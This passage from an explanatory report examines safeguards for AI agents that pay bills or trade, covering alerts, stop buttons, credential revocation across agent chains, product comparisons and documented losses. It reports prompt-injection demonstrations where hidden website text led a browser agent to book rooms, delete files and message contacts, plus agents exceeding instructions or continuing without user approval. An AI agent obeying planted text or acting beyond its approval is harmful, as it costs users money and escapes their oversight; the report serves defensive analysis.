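Alerts also give the tenant more time to report a problem. If the agent makes a wrong ACH payment on 2 November and the tenant first sees it on a statement at the end of the month, the five banking days for a reversal have passed. An alert on 2 November leaves nearly all of that time. The 60-day period for disputing a payment starts with the statement, so an alert gives the tenant extra time there too. But if an alert reveals that a thief has the tenant's card, the two business days to report the theft and keep the $50 liability limit may start when the tenant reads the alert, so reporting it the same day is safest.

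An alert should go somewhere the agent can't reach. Email is a poor choice if the agent can delete messages or create a filter that hides them. The bank should also send an alert when someone adds a payee, connects a new agent or changes the phone number on the account, because these changes often come before a loss.

An alert, like a confirmation prompt, should show when the agent is paying an account for the first time. An alert about an instant payment arrives after the money has gone, so it helps most when the bank holds first payments to new payees.

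### Switching the agent off

A tenant who sees the $1,800 alert will probably press the stop button in the agent's app. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs an agent's tools, that software should then start no new tool or model requests, clear every open request for approval, and stop any helper agents. It should later give the model a true account of what happened.

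Real software does not always work this way. In one failure the study describes, an approval request stayed on the screen after the user had stopped the agent, and pressing "Allow" still ran the step. In another, the software closed an approval request because of the stop but reported it to the model as a denial by the user. If a tenant then restarted the agent, it might not pay a bill because of a denial the tenant never made.

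*Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports tests of stop and timeout controls in six toolkits for building agents. LangGraph.js confirmed that it had cancelled an action, but the action took effect afterwards. In LlamaIndex Workflows, the cancel command did not reach work running in a separate thread, so that work also finished after the cancellation. CrewAI raised a timeout error only once the task was complete. A "cancelled" message from an agent's software is therefore weak evidence that no money moved.

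The stop button also leaves the agent's permission at the bank in place. The tenant has to withdraw it on the bank's own website or app, which should cancel the refresh token so that the agent can no longer obtain new access tokens.

After a user revokes an agent's access, a token the agent already has may keep working until it expires. This can happen if the bank checks only the token's signature and expiry time, and doesn't check each request against a list of withdrawn permissions. An agent making one $200 payment a second could then empty a $5,000 account in 25 seconds. Checking the list takes a little time, but seems well worth it for payments.

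### Payments already under way

Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revoking an agent's access depends on how far an action has progressed. Revocation can block a request the agent has not yet sent. Once the bank has the request, only the bank can stop it, and a message that has reached its recipient can't be recalled. The tenant should also check for scheduled payments, because a bank may treat these as its own instructions and still make the payments after the agent loses access.

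If the agent asks the bank to pay $180 and the connection fails before the bank replies, neither the agent nor the tenant knows whether the payment went through. Revoking the agent's access stops it from trying again, but the first attempt may have succeeded, so a tenant who immediately pays by hand may pay twice. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the permission behind it until the service confirms what happened. With the log, the tenant could ask the bank about request 5521.

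### When the agent has the password

If the tenant shared a password, the bank has no separate permission to revoke. The tenant has to change the password and sign out every device, because a new password does not always end sessions that are already open. The tenant should also check that the email address and phone number for password resets are still their own. If the tenant used the same password elsewhere, those accounts need new passwords too.

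A bank may remove an agent before the customer does. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026), large US banks are detecting and deleting outside agents that take actions in customers' accounts. This could stop a wrong payment, but it could also interrupt a correct one. For example, a tenant who doesn't know that the bank removed the agent may assume it has paid the electricity bill.

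### Agents that pass work to other agents

The tenant's agent may have given part of the task, and some of its access, to other agents. South calls revocation along such a chain of agents "largely unsolved". It is hardest when an agent can copy a token with narrower permissions and pass the copy on without contacting the bank, because the bank may not know the copy exists.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of an agent that queues a task with another service before being shut down. The user then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees that its program has closed, so the agent appears to have stopped. The queued task can still run because none of these steps removed it.

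One proposed solution starts by recording a cut-off, after which nobody can issue new access under the old permission. Each service then sets up a "fence" that refuses late work based on that permission, and the service accounts for any work it has passed to another service. The system reports that the agent's authority has ended only when all the records agree. If a service doesn't reply, the result is "indeterminate", however long the user waits.

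In their tests, work that the agent had already scheduled still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that had a cut-off but no fences. The system blocked it in both runs that had a cut-off and fences, and in two others that involved a restart and an outdated process. The results show that the fences matter, but the tests did not involve real banks or other outside services. The method also requires every service to cooperate. If a bank provides no way to check or block pending work, the result would be indeterminate.

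Cutting off too much is a problem as well. Suppose the tenant and a flatmate have each allowed the same agent to pay shared bills. If the tenant withdraws permission, the agent should lose access to the tenant's account but keep the flatmate's. *VERA* (2026) treats the permissions as a map of links and defines what revocation should remove:

```
S = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)
```

When delegation links are withdrawn, an agent that relied on them loses its authority unless it has another valid route to it. *VERA* does not specify how quickly every service should be notified of the withdrawal.

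Two other approaches address the delay. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a service that revokes access immediately notifies other services, so they do not have to wait for a token to expire. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which the main agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, its helpers lose their access within a limited time. A network failure could presumably also cut off helpers that were working properly.

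### How much an agent can do after revocation

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulated four ways of revoking access and counted the unauthorised actions that followed. One of its three scenarios had ten payment agents working in a three-level chain, and another had a single sales agent taking 100 actions per unit of simulated time.

| Method | Payment agents | Fast sales agent |
|---|---|---|
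| Notify every agent immediately | 14.9 | 500 |
| Wait for the credential to expire | 29.9 | 6,000 |
| Have agents check at intervals | 35.3 | 2,400 |
| Limit the number of actions per credential | 32.3 | 50 |

Even with immediate notification, the payment agents could take about 15 actions before the messages arrived. The methods differed less in that simulation because the agents acted slowly. For the fast agent, a credential that worked only 50 times was far safer than one that expired after a set time, because a faster agent can take more actions within a time limit. However, the agent has to renew a use-limited credential more often. Parakhin puts renewals at 2% of actions for a limit of 50 and 10% for a limit of ten.

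These results come from a model with chosen delays, not from real banks, and public figures on how quickly banks cut off an agent are scarce. The principle is still useful for the electricity bill. If each credential allows one payment of up to $200, an agent with a single credential can spend at most $200 after the tenant revokes its access, however fast the agent acts. Limiting the amount as well as the number of payments matters because Parakhin warns that an attacker could use the remaining actions to do the most damage.

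### The log as a target

Parakhin also notes that revoking a credential does not erase what the agent has already learned. An agent that has read the tenant's bank statements may keep them in its memory, and the provider may keep them in its log. A complete log might contain the tenant's balances, bills, private messages and one-time codes, along with messages from the landlord, who never agreed to the agent reading or storing them. A thief with the log could learn most of what the bank account and mailbox contained without access to either.

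Otsuka and colleagues point out that even when the contents are hidden, the times and places at which an agent proves its identity can reveal a detailed pattern of behaviour. Investigators need to connect these events, but privacy depends on keeping them separate, and Otsuka and colleagues find no current system that meets both needs. South suggests cryptographic proofs that let an agent show it has permission without revealing whose agent it is, but considers them hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulations.

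A provider can still reduce the risk by storing less. It could leave out one-time codes and unrelated emails. It could also store a hash of the electricity bill and leave the bill itself with the tenant, who could later prove that it was the document the agent read. But if the tenant lost the bill, the hash could not show that the amount due was $180.

The provider must also decide how long to keep each entry. A US customer may need evidence of a payment for a few months, and a UK customer for 13 months or more. The provider could keep payment entries for that long and delete the mailbox contents within days, unless the tenant reports a problem.

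## How well current products protect the user

A customer can use only the limits, alerts and stop buttons that a product's maker has built. Products that let agents trade usually confine the agent to a separate balance or require the user to approve each order. General browser agents can do far more, including paying an electricity bill, but they rely much more on the model to pause for the user's approval.

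### Enforced by software or left to the model

A safeguard is enforced outside the model if ordinary software blocks the action regardless of what the model outputs, as when a card issuer declines a purchase above a monthly limit. A safeguard is left to the model if developers have only trained or instructed the agent to follow it, as when an agent is told to ask the user before paying.

A card limit still applies when an email misleads the agent, because the email cannot change the limit. The customer can also check the limit beforehand, whereas nobody can list in advance every case in which a model will fail to ask for approval. An enforced limit does not protect customers who set it too high or switch it off.

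The table rates nine products, including Interactive Brokers (a US brokerage), Coinbase (a cryptocurrency exchange) and Public (an investing app). The ratings are based on descriptions by providers or journalists from between May and December 2026, not on tests, and most companies explain little about the software behind a safeguard. The entries for Coinbase and Public rely on Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), a review of the companies' published terms. "Undocumented" means that the sources for a product do not describe the safeguard, although it may exist.

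| Product | Kind of access | Reading separate from acting | Spending limit | Confirmation | Undo | Log | Off switch | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Finances (Nov) | Data through Plaid | Enforced: reading only | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Undocumented | Enforced: disconnect | User, for their own decisions |
| ChatGPT cloud browser (Nov) | Signed-in browser session | Left to the model | Undocumented | Left to the model | Absent | Progress shown in the chat | Enforced: clear the site's data | Undocumented |
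| Meta's Muse with Plaid (Oct) | Data through Plaid, plus any passwords the user shares | Enforced for Plaid data only | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Robinhood trading account (May–Oct) | Robinhood's own agent, or an outside agent through MCP | Enforced: trades in one account only | Enforced: the account's balance | Own agents: enforced unless switched off. Outside agents: left to the model | Absent once a trade executes | Enforced: activity feed and alerts | Enforced: disconnect | Customer |
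| Robinhood agent card (from May) | Virtual card number | Absent, but covers one card only | Enforced: monthly limit | Enforced if switched on | Absent, but card disputes are possible | Enforced: card history | Enforced: delete the card | Customer, within credit card law |
| Scalable Capital (Dec) | Outside agent through MCP | Enforced: permission levels | Undocumented | Enforced: in the bank's app | Absent once a trade executes | Enforced: activity feed and alerts | Enforced: deactivate | Customer |
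| Interactive Brokers (June) | Connection in Claude or ChatGPT | Enforced: drafts orders only | Undocumented | Enforced: separate approval tab | Absent once a trade executes | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Coinbase for Agents (Aug) | Separate sub-account | Undocumented | Enforced: total and per trade | Undocumented | Absent once a trade executes | Undocumented | Undocumented | Customer |
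| Public's agents (Aug) | Agent inside the brokerage account | Undocumented | Undocumented | Enforced once, before the agent starts | Absent once a trade executes | Undocumented | Undocumented | Customer |

### Robinhood limits the money at risk

Robinhood's trading product protects customers mainly by keeping most of their money out of the agent's reach. The customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT, opens a dedicated account for it and decides how much to deposit. A customer with $5,000 who deposits $400 in that account has $400 at risk.

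Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten functions the agent can use. Eight look things up or simulate an order, one places an order for shares, and one cancels an open order. None withdraws money, so an attacker who controlled the agent could not use them to send the $400 to a stranger. An attacker might still profit by persuading many agents to buy a little-traded share that the attacker wants to sell.

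At launch, agents could trade only shares and could not bet on a fall in price. Robinhood (2026) planned to add options, futures and cryptocurrency. The company warns that customers can lose more than they invested with some options strategies. If agents could use those strategies, the tenant could lose more than the $400.

The separate account does much less to protect privacy. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and transaction history. Once this information reaches the company behind the agent, that company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

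How trade approval works on Robinhood depends on whether the customer uses an outside agent or one of Robinhood's own. Customers can review an outside agent's trades first, but Robinhood warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation, so it seems to be up to the agent to ask. Robinhood began offering its own agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model and can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals as on by default. Customers can turn the approvals off, and they bear the losses either way, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026).

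A Robinhood customer who gets an alert about a bad trade can disconnect the agent with one tap. This prevents further trades but does not reverse those already made, and Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may be hard to stop in real time. The company also plans a feature called Loops, with which an agent could trade overnight. If the customer sleeps through the alerts, only the account's balance limits the loss until they wake up and disconnect the agent.

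Robinhood promises that its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, which would be valuable in a dispute. But the customer instructs an outside agent in another company's app, and Robinhood says it does not monitor such agents, so it is unclear how its staff would see the original request.

The terms put all the risk of an agent's trades on the customer. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that following one is like asking the internet or a friend. That comparison fits an agent that suggests trades better than one that makes them with the customer's money. Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable. At the banking conference that American Banker covered in June, the consultant Meena Athinathan praised Robinhood's controls but said regulators had not yet agreed on who is responsible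 when an agent fails.

### Scalable Capital requires the customer's approval

Scalable Capital, the German bank that opened its platform to AI assistants in August, relies on customer approval instead of a separate balance. Under its *Agentic Investing*, the customer approves each order in the bank's own app before it goes through, and agents never handle payments. An agent working in ChatGPT or Claude cannot press a button in that app, so an order needs the customer's approval even if the agent fails to ask for it.

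In August, Scalable Capital promised that users would approve actions before they were executed, but did not specify where users would give that approval. Approval in the chat would have been a weaker safeguard. It isn't clear whether the bank has since changed the product or only its description.

Scalable Capital's launch statement (2026) lists further safeguards. Customers must sign in with two-factor authentication when they connect an agent and again at regular intervals. They can make deposits and withdrawals only on the bank's website or in its app. Before every trade, the bank provides cost information that the customer must explicitly confirm. Customers can also limit an agent to read-only access and switch off its access at any time.

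Suppose a customer with €5,000 at Scalable asks an agent to buy €180 of a fund, and the agent enters €1,800. Scalable describes no separate spending limit for agents, so the order reaches the approval screen. The customer can refuse it there, but one who taps "approve" out of habit buys ten times the intended amount. At Robinhood, the same mistake would fail even with approvals off if the agent's account held only $400, because the account couldn't cover the order. Scalable's design therefore works best for attentive customers, while Robinhood's also gives inattentive customers some protection.

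Scalable's agents can also set up savings plans, which buy the same investment repeatedly. If a customer carelessly approves a plan, it could make a mistaken purchase every month until they notice.

Other brokers set similar limits. At Interactive Brokers, the AI can only propose trades, and the client approves them in a separate tab, according to Good Money Guide's *Interactive Brokers connects client portfolios to Claude in AI trading push*. *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (Praissman, 2026) explains that setup requires no coding. ThinkMarkets lets an agent trade without the customer opening the trading platform, but the agent cannot deposit or withdraw money. The company says this restriction is "by design and not by policy", according to Finance Magnates' *ThinkMarkets Launches MCP Server*.

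Public and the US finance company SoFi ask for approval much earlier. Finder reports that Public's customers approve each agent before it goes live, and that SoFi's customers set trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices. This spares customers many prompts, but they approve an agent or rule without seeing the specific trades it will later produce.

### A browser agent that signs in as the customer

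A browser agent can pay an electricity bill, which none of these trading products can do. OpenAI's best-known browser agent, ChatGPT agent, is no longer available, and OpenAI's document *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work. This newer product has a cloud browser, which runs on a separate computer and can keep working after the user closes their own.

OpenAI loosened the cloud browser's limits within a few months. In July, the browser could only open public web pages, and a task stopped if it required a login or a payment. By November, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described how to sign in to websites and told users to expect a confirmation request before a payment.

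OpenAI takes care to protect the user's password at login. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into a secure form that the agent's model cannot see, and OpenAI does not store it. But the agent stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. A user who signs in to pay one bill may therefore leave the agent signed in for its next task, even if that task is unrelated.

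The website receives the customer's session, as in impersonation, but can also detect the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser signs its requests, so a website can verify that they come from ChatGPT. A bank could use the signature to refuse the agent or give it a lower limit. The agent may be harder to distinguish from the customer on a desktop computer, where a Chrome extension can use a session the customer already has open, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

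By default, ChatGPT's agent requests approval before it visits a new website. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* confirms this setting and notes that consequential actions need a separate confirmation. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" before payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, and the user replies in the chat. OpenAI doesn't describe anything outside the model that would stop a payment if the model failed to request confirmation, so it is safest to assume that this safeguard depends on the model.

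The desktop app adds checks when a website offers its own tools to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT reviews each call before making it, and asks the user to confirm immediately before it shares sensitive information, even if they have already approved the task. The two checks are not independent, because ChatGPT carries out both, but the second may well catch some of the first one's mistakes.

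Earlier OpenAI products relied more on supervision by the user. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the agent pauses on certain sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. OpenAI describes no similar rule for the cloud browser, which would be much less appealing if the user had to watch it.

### Paying the electricity bill with the browser agent

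Suppose that the tenant has connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and has an online account with City Electric, which has the tenant's checking account details on file. The errand might go as follows:

1. The agent finds the November bill in the mailbox and asks to open City Electric's website.
2. The tenant checks the address, allows the visit and signs in through the secure form.
3. The agent opens the billing page, which shows $180 due, and selects the checking account.
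4. It asks in the chat whether to pay City Electric $180, and the tenant agrees.
5. The agent submits the payment, saves the receipt and asks whether to email it to the landlord.

For a payment on the electricity company's website, the company supplies both the amount and its own account details. This is safer than copying them from a bill into a bank's payment form, because a forged email could give a different account number.

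If the agent enters $1,800 instead of $180, the confirmation request is the main protection. OpenAI describes no spending limit, so a distracted user who approves the request will send the money unless City Electric rejects overpayments. The agent writes the request, so the request might show $180 when the form contains $1,800. The user could catch this by opening the browser to check the form, but few people would do so for a routine bill.

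A counterfeit bill could link to the impostor's website. The tenant could notice the strange address when the agent asks permission to visit it, and again if the site requires a login. If the site requested only a card payment, the check on login pages might never run. The impostor would still need a card number, which OpenAI tells users not to type into the chat.

The danger is greater if the tenant signs in to the bank instead. Several large US banks would refuse the agent, but at a bank that allows it, the agent could open any page the tenant can. Only the bank's ordinary customer limits would then put a fixed cap on a run of unwanted payments. The model's training and its habit of asking first may be very reliable safeguards against a hidden instruction in the mailbox, but they are no guarantee. Clearing the bank's data from the cloud browser afterwards would at least sign the agent out.

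The email has similar weaknesses. An approval request that names the landlord's address and the attachment gives the tenant a fair chance of noticing a mistake, but only if the agent sends one and the tenant reads it.

### Paying the electricity bill with an agent's card

An agent can pay the same bill with Robinhood's card for agents, under firmer limits. The agent gets the number of a virtual card linked to the customer's Robinhood credit card. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent can see the virtual card's details, settings and transactions, but nothing else in the customer's Robinhood accounts. The customer must set a monthly limit unless they choose to approve each purchase in Robinhood's banking app.

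The card does not shop or pay by itself. The agent still has to reach City Electric's payment page, perhaps with a browser like ChatGPT's, and ask Robinhood for the card number when it gets there. Suppose that the tenant has turned approvals off and set a limit of $200 a month:

- A correct payment of $180 goes through, and $20 remains for the rest of the month.
- A payment of $1,800 fails, whatever the agent has read.
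- A payment of $180 to an impostor goes through, because Robinhood describes no list of permitted payees.
- Further unwanted payments can total at most $20 that month.
- The receipt can still go to the wrong person, because the card has no control over email.

With approvals on, the tenant would also have a chance to stop the payment to the impostor. The approval request appears in Robinhood's app, not in the chat, so a misled agent cannot skip it. Using both approvals and a limit would be safer than using only one.

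The card cannot draw on the $5,000 in the checking account, and the tenant pays the credit card bill later. Robinhood's terms make the customer "solely responsible" for purchases made on instructions given to the agent, but they cannot remove the customer's rights under credit card law. The tenant could also delete the virtual card after each bill, so a thief who copied the number could not use it.

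This option was available at launch only to customers with Robinhood's Gold Card, so many tenants cannot use it. Not all the big shopping assistants are moving towards making payments themselves. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that ChatGPT now concentrates on helping people find and compare products, while merchants keep control of payment. Shoppers therefore avoid the risk of the agent making a purchase, but it can still recommend a bad product.

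### ChatGPT Finances and Muse

Some products avoid payment mistakes by only reading accounts. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a feature for US users that shows balances, bills and subscriptions through Plaid. The feature can show the tenant that the electricity bill is higher than usual, but it cannot pay the bill, make a trade or change account settings. If the tenant disconnects it, OpenAI and Plaid delete the account data within 30 days. Account data in old conversations remains until the tenant deletes those conversations.

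These restrictions apply only to ChatGPT's Finances connection. The same customer may also have the cloud browser, which can make payments. Someone who has read that ChatGPT "cannot" pay bills might be surprised when the browser offers to do so.

Hong reports that Meta's Muse can collect balances, investments and mortgage information through Plaid, and that Meta promotes it for sending email and booking travel. The Plaid connection does not let Muse move money. But that restriction offers little protection if the tenant also gives Muse a bank password and access to a mailbox, because Muse could read the $5,000 balance through Plaid and then log in to the bank to spend it.

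### What the tests measure

Few good test results exist for these exact products. The most relevant figure on confirmation, the 91% in OpenAI's system card, is for ChatGPT agent, which the company has since withdrawn. The cloud browser may do better with newer models, but the user is often away while it works. The figure also does not show whether users read the confirmation requests.

Prompt-injection rates usually describe a model, but a product can be safer or less safe than the model it uses. Robinhood's September demonstration, for example, offered Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which resisted Gray Swan's attackers less well than the newer Opus 5. Robinhood's narrow set of functions would prevent many of the harms in a general test like this, such as emailing private files. But the test did not cover whether false news about a company could lead an agent to buy its shares, which is probably the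 more serious risk for a trading account.

Outside researchers have tested consumer browser agents, though mostly older ones. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) reports that hidden text on a malicious website could trick Atlas into booking a hotel room, deleting files or messaging the user's contacts. The security company SquareX also led Atlas to a fake login page for Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI replied that its controls stop the agent from running code, downloading files or using autofill data, and that users must watch some sensitive tasks. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible in October 2025, but not how often they succeeded. The cloud browser's check for deceptive login pages addresses the kind of attack SquareX staged, but OpenAI does not say how many such pages it catches.

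The 2025 AI Agent Index surveyed published safety information for 30 agents and found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. Its entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent lists a visible trace of the agent's actions, a stop button and compulsory approval for some tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart. It also notes that the agent could sometimes continue if the user did not answer a request for feedback, so users could not rely on silence to stop it. The index does not test these controls, so a stop button that often fails would get the same entry as one that always works.

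### Documented losses

In February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account. This is the clearest public case of an agent losing a large sum, though it did not involve any of these products. An OpenAI employee had built the agent, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Finder reports that the error came within three days of the agent going live.

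An instruction not to make mistakes is a very weak safeguard because it gives the software nothing to check. A cap of $100 on each transfer would have allowed the tip and blocked the rest. Coinbase for Agents lets customers cap the size of each trade and the total capital. These caps should greatly reduce the damage from a similar mistake in trading, but whether they also cover gifts to strangers depends on how Coinbase applies them.

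The Securities Investor Protection Corporation protects US brokerage customers for up to $500,000, including $250,000 in cash, but only if a brokerage fails and their assets are missing. As Finder explains, it does not pay when an agent buys a share that the customer did not want or that then falls in value.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a customer losing money because of an agent's mistake in any of the nine products. There have been reports of agents exceeding their instructions inside US bank accounts, but they did not confirm any such loss. In late October, TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* noted that there was no confirmed epidemic of assistants emptying people's savings.

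This is mildly reassuring, but most of these products are only months old, and news outlets rarely report losses as small as $180. Use is growing quickly. By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for their own agents, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, according to Roberts. That would be about 200 times a day per account, so the figure presumably includes requests for prices and other data. Robinhood can count the orders agents place, but it can't tell from an order alone whether the agent bought what the customer asked for or misunderstood the request.
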